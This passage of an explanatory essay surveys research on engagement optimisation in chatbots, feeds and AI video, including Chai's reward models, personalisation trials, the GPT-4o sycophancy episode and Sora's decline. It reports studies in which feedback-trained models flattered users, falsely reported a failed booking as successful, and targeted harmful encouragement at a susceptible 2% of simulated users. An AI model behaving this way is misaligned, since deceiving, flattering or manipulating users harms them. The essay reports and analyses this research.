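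One experiment found that autoplay prolongs viewing. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) had some of 76 American Netflix users turn the feature off, which reduced their daily viewing and shortened their sessions. The sample was small, and results from Netflix series may not apply to feeds of 20-second clips.

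The evidence on notifications is more mixed. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) found that people felt better and more attentive when their notifications arrived in three daily batches. People who received none gained little and felt more anxious. These effects on mood don't show how much notifications add to total use.

The argument that endless scroll holds attention rests mainly on how it works, while the argument about unpredictable rewards rests on an analogy with animals, which keep pressing a lever longer when food arrives irregularly. TikTok experiments by Gunschera and colleagues found no extra persistence of this kind in people who felt addicted to the app, but the results were inconclusive.

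### Training chatbots on users' reactions

A chatbot can draft several replies and rank them, much as a feed ranks posts. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this on its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters.

The company started with records of 50 million partial conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second and usually smaller model that takes a conversation and a possible reply and estimates how the user will react. On the live app, the chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only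 the one with the highest estimate:

chosen reply = the draft with the highest estimated probability that the user will continue

The labels are flawed from the user's point of view, because a reply that solved their problem or persuaded them to go to bed would count as a failure.

Chai tested the system by randomly assigning new users, at least 10,000 per group, to chatbots with or without a reward model. One 30-day experiment compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different. The gains are relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

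| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The last figure means that if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 130 were. Irvine and colleagues put the uncertainty in the retention gains at about 4.5 percentage points either way. Conversations grew by up to 70% with other settings and more training data.

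The company also tried training on users' star ratings. A reward model that predicted the top rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The ratings carried little information, since 84% of them were the maximum. Even so, as in the Twitter study, optimising for what people said they liked had a different effect from optimising for what kept them using the service.

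In the same tests, adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. The reward model that made people press the button for another reply less often also brought more of them back. Some critics compare this button to the lever of a slot machine because each press brings a new random result. The finding counts against that comparison, although the replies had presumably improved too.

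A company ran these tests on its own product, using a language model that is tiny by current standards, and the paper still has the letter X in place of some figures. The experiments show that a company can increase chatbot use by selecting replies for engagement. Nobody asked users whether they would have preferred to talk less, so the experiments cannot show that they would have.

The technique has since spread to much larger companies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a Meta language model optimised for social engagement over 15 rounds of improvement and used by millions of people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Also at Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues built a system that predicts how a change to a chatbot will affect engagement before users see it (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026). They checked it against 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments. Live tests take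 time and need many users, so prediction lets developers screen far more versions. Researchers can also train a model without real users. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), a simulated user reacted to possible replies, and the language model learned to prefer the ones that drew better reactions.

### How training can single out susceptible users

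Chai's system chose among drafts without changing the chatbot that wrote them. A stronger method adjusts the language model itself, making it more likely to write the kind of reply that earned a good reaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

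Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users said they were tempted and approved of the encouragement. It also learned to report a successful booking when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure.

In the most striking experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs up for encouragement and a thumbs down for sensible advice, that the other 980 do the reverse, and that each thumb is worth one point up or down:

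- sensible advice for everyone earns 980 − 20 = 960 points;
- encouragement for everyone earns 20 − 980 = −960 points;
- encouragement for the 20 and sensible advice for the rest earns 1,000 points.

Training that maximises approval therefore favours the third strategy whenever the model can distinguish the groups, and personalisation gives it the information to do so.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem, and missed it completely when only 2% of users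 were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and acknowledge that some of the users' behaviour was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are small and old compared with the chatbots people use now. The experiment shows that the incentive exists and that training can lead a model to act on it. It does not show whether any company's product has singled out vulnerable people in this way. Within six months, however, one of the milder behaviours had appeared in the most widely used chatbot in the world.

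### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Training can produce it without anyone asking for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on approval, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, the reward model will learn to score flattering answers slightly higher. The chatbot can raise its score this way on every answer, so a slight preference among raters may lead to constant flattery.

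On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update after users in a live trial appeared to like it.

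This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and no outsider has rerun the training. Still, it fits the simulations well, since ratings from real users pushed a released product towards flattery while the usual checks looked fine. The training aimed for approval rather than time spent, so the episode supports only a broader version of premise 1, that optimising for users' immediate reactions can work against their interests.

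Approval training may not be the whole cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results on when sycophancy first appears. One group found it in models not yet trained on ratings, but a later check on OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce the finding. Another found that it grew with model size and with training to follow instructions. A warm manner can also contribute. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, especially when users had stated a false belief.

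Newer models do better on some measures. In the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported early measurements in which sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Results are less encouraging under broader definitions of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues, whose results appear in the 2026 review, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models protected users' feelings and self-image 45 percentage points more often on average. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of cases. A company can therefore reduce blatant flattery and still have a chatbot that often sides with the user in disputes.

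### "We do not optimise for time spent"

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it judged success by whether people accomplished what they came to do, rather than by time spent or clicks. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

Both statements can be true and still leave room for concern, because return visits are also a form of engagement. Chai's second reward model barely lengthened conversations but raised the number of users active on day 30 by a quarter. A company that ignored time spent and optimised for return visits could build a strong habit in its users without breaking its word. But people also return to products that are simply useful, such as a good dictionary, so return visits alone don't show whether a product is a cause for concern.

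Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 and found that they rarely addressed addiction or loss of skills. A similar search of roughly 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences in 2025 found two on addiction. Keyword searches miss work that uses other terms, but results this sparse suggest that developers publish few measurements that others could use to check their claims.

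Narayanan argued in 2023 that outsiders need to know how a company defines engagement and which signals it uses, and that this information is more revealing than the code around it. X's release of its weights shows that a company can publish such settings and stay in business, but also that they go out of date quickly. By December 2026, according to Mick, X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" to 55.72. It had also written a rule that cancels the reply points of posts that fish for replies, but the public code lacked the final switch for that rule, so he could not confirm that it was on.

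For a chatbot, the equivalent settings are the signals used to train the reward model and the results a new version must achieve before release. Companies already run randomised tests before many releases, so an auditor could ask for the results, including those for versions the company rejected even though they increased use. If the company had rejected no such versions over several years, the claim would be hard to believe. The auditor could also have the company offer a voluntary time limit to a random sample of users, as Allcott and colleagues did, and see how many keep it. The results would have to cover the heaviest and most vulnerable users separately, because an average can hide what happens to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users. Someone would also have to read a sample of the conversations used to train the model.

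## How much personalisation adds

A company can tune a product for engagement without tailoring it to individual users. Chai, for example, used the same reward model for every user in a test group, so its results don't show how much a company gains by using knowledge about each user. Premise 2 is that using this knowledge increases engagement.

Software can fit its output to one person in three ways. It can choose existing items for that person, as a feed does. It can write a message to suit a profile, such as the reader's age, politics or personality. It can also draw on past conversations in new ones. An experiment can isolate the effect of each method by giving some people the personalised version and others the same product without it. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a human writer mixes the effect of personalisation with every other difference between them.

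### Choosing items for a user

The largest effect comes from online shopping. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) describes an experiment on about half a million visitors to the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. For half, the home page recommended products using their personal data, including what they had browsed and bought. For the rest, it used only information about the products and sellers. People whose data was not used were 75% less likely to click on a recommended product, and their purchases were worth 81% less. They also visited the site less often.

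Estimates for films and series are much smaller. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of what Netflix subscribers choose to watch, checked against a randomised experiment. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, but by only 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, an older method that infers a person's tastes from patterns in what many people have watched. This fairly simple form of personalisation therefore provides about two-thirds of the engagement that Netflix's current system gains over recommending the most popular titles to everyone. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

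According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), 80% of Netflix viewing hours come from titles recommended on the home page. This doesn't mean that viewing would fall by 80% without personalisation, because most people who sit down to watch something will find something. Shoppers may depend more on recommendations, because a shop like Alibaba sells far more products than anyone could browse, and few of them appeal to everybody.

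Personalisation can increase clicks without adding much to the time readers spend. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a 34-day test on a news site in which personalised ranking raised the share of displayed articles that readers clicked by over 14%, partly because they saw fewer headlines. The time they spent after a click rose by only 1.67%. Personalisation may have helped them find an article sooner without keeping them much longer.

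For social media, the main evidence comes from experiments that replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this for consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Time on both platforms fell substantially, by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). That paper also cites a group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. They saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

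In a later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It fell by 0.06 standard deviations among those who switched the other way, but that could be due to chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being.

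The asymmetry may arise because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts. They keep following these accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so their chronological feed still includes posts from accounts they found through it. Something similar may happen with music and podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations raised engagement, narrowed the range of what each person listened to and changed what people looked for on their own.

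These feed experiments don't isolate the effect of personalisation. A chronological feed is already personal because it shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow, so comparing it with an algorithmic feed may understate what personalisation adds. But the algorithm also favours widely popular posts and adds posts from strangers, which might raise engagement even if all users saw the same ones. The Alibaba experiment is a cleaner test because it changed only the use of personal data. However, it measured shopping, and buying more because the page shows what you were looking for is not necessarily a loss of control.

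### Writing to a profile

The best-known experiment on personalised wording is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which people debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Generated Ads* that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of debates when it had demographic information about its opponent. Measuring what that information added would require comparing GPT-4 with and without it, whereas the two-thirds figure compares GPT-4 with a human.

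*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested both generic and personalised messages. The researchers sorted American volunteers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed each person six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's own group, and others addressed a group with opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal to young, non-religious, left-leaning women. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each person saw, and people wrote the other half. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give any of it away.

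In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, each personalised post attracted 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post. The difference is about a quarter of a cent, or 0.12 standard deviations. Replacing a human writer with the AI raised the share by a similar amount, from 10.5% to 13.3%.

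The researchers used different human writers in the two studies but kept the same AI posts. Students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote the first set of human posts, while ordinary Americans wrote the second for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. Readers did not find the AI's personalised posts more persuasive than its generic ones in either study, and in the second the average ratings were almost identical, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. The statistical test found no clear difference between human and AI writers in how much personalisation helped, so these ratings do not establish that the gain in donations came from the human posts.

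In the first study, people rated AI posts aimed at the opposite group 0.34 standard deviations less persuasive than generic posts. A company that has to guess its users' traits will sometimes guess wrong, which would cancel part of any benefit from personalisation.

More intimate personalisation did no better. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050, or an AI-written letter from their own child in 2050. The letter from their child used the child's name, age, gender and location. All three described one future with strong climate policies and one with limited action.

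Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed parents' support for climate policy or their willingness to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was 4 percentage points higher after the child's letter than after the report, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The child's letter did not clearly outperform the stranger's on either measure.

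The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures: 659 who received the report, 515 who received the stranger's letter and 480 who received the child's. If the groups started out about equal in size, many more parents gave up on the letters than on the report, and those who remained may not be comparable. The parents who finished an emotional letter were probably more interested, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. The lack of an effect is therefore more convincing than it would be if the bias had made the letters look less effective.

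The evidence from advertising is mixed as well. Meguellati and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write one-line advertisements for an invented phone, aimed at people high in openness (an interest in new ideas and experiences) or in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Among the 400 participants, open people who saw the advertisement for their type rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, while less open people gave it 3.71. But anxious people who saw the advertisement for their type rated the phone slightly lower than calmer people did.

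The experiment did not include a generic advertisement. Each comparison is between different people who saw the same text, so open people may simply like new phones more. In a second experiment, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personal targeting, and participants preferred the AI's advertisements to human-made ones 59% of the time. AI can therefore improve an advertisement without knowing anything about the reader. Still, some studies with a non-personalised comparison have found that tailoring helps. The same researchers cite four by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that ChatGPT had fitted to readers' psychological profiles worked better.

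### Responding to heart rate and pupil size

Personalisation can also use a person's physical reactions during a conversation, not just a profile fixed beforehand. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The chatbot received these measurements in only some of the conversations. For the first two conversations, participants did not know that it could receive them.

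While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a large difference. Over all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of conversations without it. After they learned about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. This doesn't show that disclosure protects people, because the disclosure always came halfway through the session and opinions kept shifting at a similar rate afterwards.

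It is also unclear whether the measurements caused the effect. The chatbot received them along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, and the researchers removed both together. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off, so participants may have been responding to a more assertive style. In a preliminary check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 15% of cases when the model had only the instructions, in 3% when it had only the measurements, and in almost all cases when it had both. The measurements therefore changed the replies, but nobody checked whether the model identified people's emotions correctly. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heartbeat data would help to show whether the effect came from good tailoring or from the more assertive style. With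 24 participants, the true effect could also be much smaller than the one observed.

### Remembering past conversations

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested memory in a larger trial. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked volunteers to talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The 992 people in the analysis belonged to one of three randomly assigned groups:

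- in the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next;
- in the memory group, it received a summary of all the earlier conversations;
- in the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and their own reactions. The table shows, in points on the rating scales, the average change per day and how far the two personalised groups differed from the control group after the first conversation.

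| Rating | Change per day | Memory group, day 1 | Survey group, day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Competence of the chatbot | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | −0.34 | −0.39 |

All four ratings rose from day to day. Closeness increased by about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, while the average difference between either personalised group and the control group was less than 0.1 points. Both personalised groups noticed the personalisation, rating their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot.

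The daily increases are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. No group went without a chatbot, and the topic changed each day, so some of the increase may reflect the topics or growing familiarity with the questions.

Personalisation did affect people's willingness to take the chatbot's advice. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take it, the opposite of what critics fear. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise must have caused the difference, perhaps by making it seem presumptuous. By the fifth day, the survey group had closed about half of the gap. At the end of the trial, both personalised groups were also less inclined than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots.

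Other results are more concerning. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16 in the control group, although people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a final task, they accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for using a household object than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones.

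Participants in the trial also reported how comfortable they felt seeking advice from other people. Their comfort fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group, which finished 0.30 points above the control group on asking experts. This was the only difference between groups that remained statistically significant after the planned correction for testing many outcomes. The differences in advice-taking, disclosure and accepted suggestions came from exploratory analyses without this correction, so some may be due to chance.

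Akbulut and colleagues point out that their null results agree with earlier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only a small effect of personalisation in political persuasion, and Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing, though people saw it more as a friend. Because the DeepMind trial paid people to return every day, it can test whether memory builds closeness and reliance within a week, but not whether it increases use.

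### Why choosing may matter more than wording

A simple example helps to explain the pattern. Suppose an audience consists of five equal groups, each with a different favourite subject. People finish 60% of clips on their favourite subject and 10% of other clips. If everyone sees clips on the same one of these subjects, only one group gets its favourite, and people finish 20% of clips on average. If each group sees clips on its own favourite, people finish 60%, three times as many.

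Now suppose a charity writes five versions of an appeal, one for each group. Twelve per cent of people donate after reading the version for their own group and 10% after reading any other. Sending everyone the same version brings in 10.4% of readers, and matching raises this to 12%. The calculation is the same in both cases:

gain from personalisation = (response to a match − response to a mismatch) × share of people for whom the common version is a mismatch

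Personalisation adds 50 × 0.8 = 40 percentage points for the clips and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points for the appeals. It matters most where people's reactions differ most. Someone with no interest in fishing will skip even an excellent fishing video, but a clear and moving appeal for cancer research works on most readers whatever their age or politics, so a strong generic message leaves less room for improvement than a generic feed does.

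Recommender systems also have better information than GPT-4.5 had, because they can learn from each person's reactions to hundreds or thousands of items. GPT-4.5 was given only four facts about each reader and could not learn from a failed appeal.

A chatbot falls somewhere in between, because even one with no memory adapts to what the user has just written. The control group in the DeepMind trial had this kind of chatbot, so the trial measured what a stored history adds to a conversation that already fits the user. It does not show how much of a chatbot's pull comes from adapting within the conversation.

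### Short studies and thin profiles

These experiments may be too short, and their profiles too thin, to show what a company could do with months of someone's conversations. A person who talks to a chatbot every night may reveal debts, a failing marriage and which arguments usually persuade them. In the DeepMind trial, the chatbot used only what people had stated and had instructions not to speculate further. The researchers acknowledge that using emails, browsing history or training on a person's own data could produce different results. They also cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which users preferred models trained on their preferences to models that only received a description of them.

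Experience with feeds gives the objection some support. In an earlier Facebook test, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* also cites, a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by only 3% after ten days, but time spent was still falling when the test ended. A five-day trial could miss an effect that builds this slowly. Its averages could also hide a strong effect on a few people, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

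There are also reasons to doubt that more data would make personalisation much more effective. At Netflix, switching from popularity-based recommendations to an old method of personalisation added twice as much engagement as all the refinements since. At Alibaba, losing personalised recommendations reduced browsing and purchases most among newer customers, about whom the company presumably knew least, although regular customers may have known where to find what they wanted. A longer record of each person would also do little to improve the wording of messages if most people respond to the same good arguments.

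The objection is strongest where a chatbot can learn from each person's reactions. Chai's method already produced text by choosing among drafts. If a similar system learned separately from each user's responses, it would have the kind of feedback that makes recommender systems effective.

Companies could measure the effect of long-term memory with a method Netflix already uses. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes how Netflix kept a control group on an older version of its recommender system in 2025 while other users received each improvement. A chatbot company could leave memory off for a random sample of users for six months, compare how often they and other users return, and ask both groups whether they would like to use the product less.

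## AI-generated video feeds

In the experiments on personalisation, choosing items for people had larger effects than rewriting messages for them. A feed of AI-generated video could both pick clips that suit a viewer and make new ones. Premise 2 holds for video only if such a feed keeps people watching longer than a feed of human-made clips does, or leaves them with less control over when they stop. That would be hard, because users of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram already average more than an hour a day.

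### Short video made by people

Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, examine how short-form video relates to people's mental state. Both report correlation coefficients (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two measurements do not rise or fall together. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

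*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025) covers 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer attention (r = −0.38), weaker impulse control (−0.41) and, less strongly, poorer mental health (−0.21). The American magazine Reason (2025) objected that the results on cognition came from "14 Chinese studies" and showed only that people addicted to TikTok are addicted to it. According to the news site Silicon Canals, minutes watched had only a weak link to cognition and a still weaker one to mental health, while scores on addiction-style questionnaires had much stronger links.

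Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, found the same split in a review of 58 studies. They separated problematic use from routine use, meaning simply how long or how often people watched:

| Outcome | r with problematic use | r with routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.44 | 0.23 |

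Problematic use is associated with about 12% of the variation in depression, and routine use with less than 1%. Leaving out any one of several studies makes the link between routine use and depression statistically insignificant. The figure for routine use and stress comes from a single study.

The gap fits the earlier distinction between heavy and compulsive use, but the questionnaires account for part of it. Tang and colleagues describe problematic use as involving emotional distress, so a scale of problematic use will tend to correlate with depression and anxiety even if the videos cause neither. Lonely or bored people may also turn to short videos for relief. Of the 58 studies, 55 took place in China and 52 were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time. The pooled analysis used only the first measurement from the studies that followed people for longer.

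The evidence on young people is no stronger. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and rated the certainty of 12 as low and 30 as very low. None used phone or app logs, and definitions of excessive viewing ranged from two hours a day to seven. One study recorded the brain activity of 29 Austrian students as they watched for rare shapes on a screen. The 14 who said they watched short videos for more than four hours a day had a weaker response to those shapes, which usually indicates reduced attention, but the study could not establish whether the heavy viewing came first.

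Some studies look more closely at how people use the apps. *Longitudinal Associations of Active Versus Passive TikTok Use with Depression* links passive use to more depression and active use to less. Park (2026), in *The Dark Side of AI-Driven Short-Form Personalized Recommendations*, links the feedback that South Korean students gave the algorithm to deeper immersion, stronger habits and problematic use. This would fit premise 2, but people who watch the most also give an algorithm the most feedback, so heavy viewing might explain the link.

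*An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students*, a randomised trial, recruited students who overused short videos but assigned them to Tai Chi rather than to less viewing. Overusers did worse than other students on two attention tests, by 0.42 and 0.38 standard deviations. Tai Chi improved their sustained attention by 0.49 standard deviations, but the benefit faded after the classes ended. Exercise might improve anyone's attention, so this improvement is not evidence of what caused the deficit.

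### The launch and closure of Sora

Sam Altman told a podcast that while OpenAI was building Sora, he used TikTok's human-made feed to learn how it worked. "I made myself get addicted to TikTok," he said. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that he deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday.

Meta launched Vibes in late September 2025, and OpenAI released Sora on 30 September. Both recommended videos based on what each person had already engaged with, according to O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. OpenAI promised to poll users periodically about their well-being. Although Sora was invitation-only, it reached a million downloads within five days, according to *Dream machine* (2026).

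OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) sets out the feed's ranking rules as of February 2026. OpenAI said it was designing the ranking to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and posts from a user's connections over posts from strangers. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could switch off personalisation for teenagers. Ranking signals included views, likes, comments, remixes, the user's city and, unless the user opted out, their ChatGPT history. Sora could therefore draw on both a record of someone's tastes and what they had told a chatbot, the combination Axios had warned about, but only to choose among clips that other people had requested.

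OpenAI did not publish weights for these signals, so outsiders could not check whether the ranking followed the principles. (X later published the weights for its own feed.) The list of signals also did not include the answers to the well-being polls.

Interest in the Sora app faded within months. People downloaded it 3.3 million times in November 2025 but only 1.1 million times the following February, and fewer than 5% of users were still active after 30 days, according to *Shutting Down the Sora App Makes Sense* (2026), a post on a personal website. The retention figure needs some caution given its source, but *Why Sora failed*, by the research firm Sacra, gives almost the same download numbers. Daily users peaked at about a million shortly after launch and soon fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

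OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product went offline on 26 April. The reported reasons mostly concern computing power. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that OpenAI had already moved its processors to a new model for coding and business customers. The Sora team had proposed training another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but the company decided against the expense. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed a lot of server capacity. The headline of Constantin's article attributes the closure to the same cause as Altman's break with TikTok, but the article itself, like the other reports, gives computing costs as the reason.

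Estimates of those costs differ widely. Sacra puts spending on video generation at $15 million a day and the cost of a ten-second clip at about $1.30, which implies about 11.5 million clips a day. There were at most a million daily users, so each would have had to make 11 or 12 clips a day on average, unless business customers made a large share. At the same price, $1 million would pay for fewer than 800,000 clips, which is easier to reconcile with the number of users.

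Sora may return without its video feed. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that wanted to adapt the model and sell it as a tool or service for professional film-making. The founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

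Vibes has lasted longer. Meta began testing it as a separate app in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026), and in August one of Meta's help pages still described Vibes apps and websites, which were not yet available everywhere. Meta also reported that people generated three times as much content in its Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as in the last quarter of 2024. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* points out that the comparison is skewed because Vibes did not exist in the earlier period. The figure also doesn't show how much of that content people watched.

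### Why Sora's decline is hard to interpret

Sora lost nearly all its users within a month, despite an enormous launch, a personalised feed and access to ChatGPT histories. A sceptic about premise 2 could argue that a product people find impossible to put down would rarely do so badly. This is a fair point against the strongest predictions, in which AI video captivates most people who try it.

Sora's closure adds little to that argument, because each additional clip cost OpenAI money and a more popular app might have lost more and closed sooner. The fall in use is more informative, but it has several possible explanations.

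Fading novelty may be one reason users left Sora. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson reported that people who loved the app lost surprising amounts of time to making videos, more than to browsing them. He found Meta's Vibes better for passive watching, though almost everyone else disagreed. If users mainly came to put themselves and their friends into absurd scenes, they may have left once the joke wore off, and their leaving would be weak evidence of whether people enjoy watching AI clips.

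Sora's content rules and competition from other products may also have driven users away. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes Sora users who complained that the app blocked innocent requests, gave no explanation and kept changing its rules. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora's model had fallen behind competing ones, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. Feeds of mostly human-made video were also improving. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company update, reports that changes to ranking raised views of feed and video posts on Facebook by 7% in the last quarter of 2025.

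If Sora's ranking followed its stated principles and favoured making videos over watching them, the app was a poor test of how long a company could hold viewers by optimising for watch time. A retention rate is also an average. If 4% of November's downloads led to lasting use, about 130,000 people stayed, and nobody has published figures on whether they watched more than they wanted to.

### AI clips in ordinary feeds

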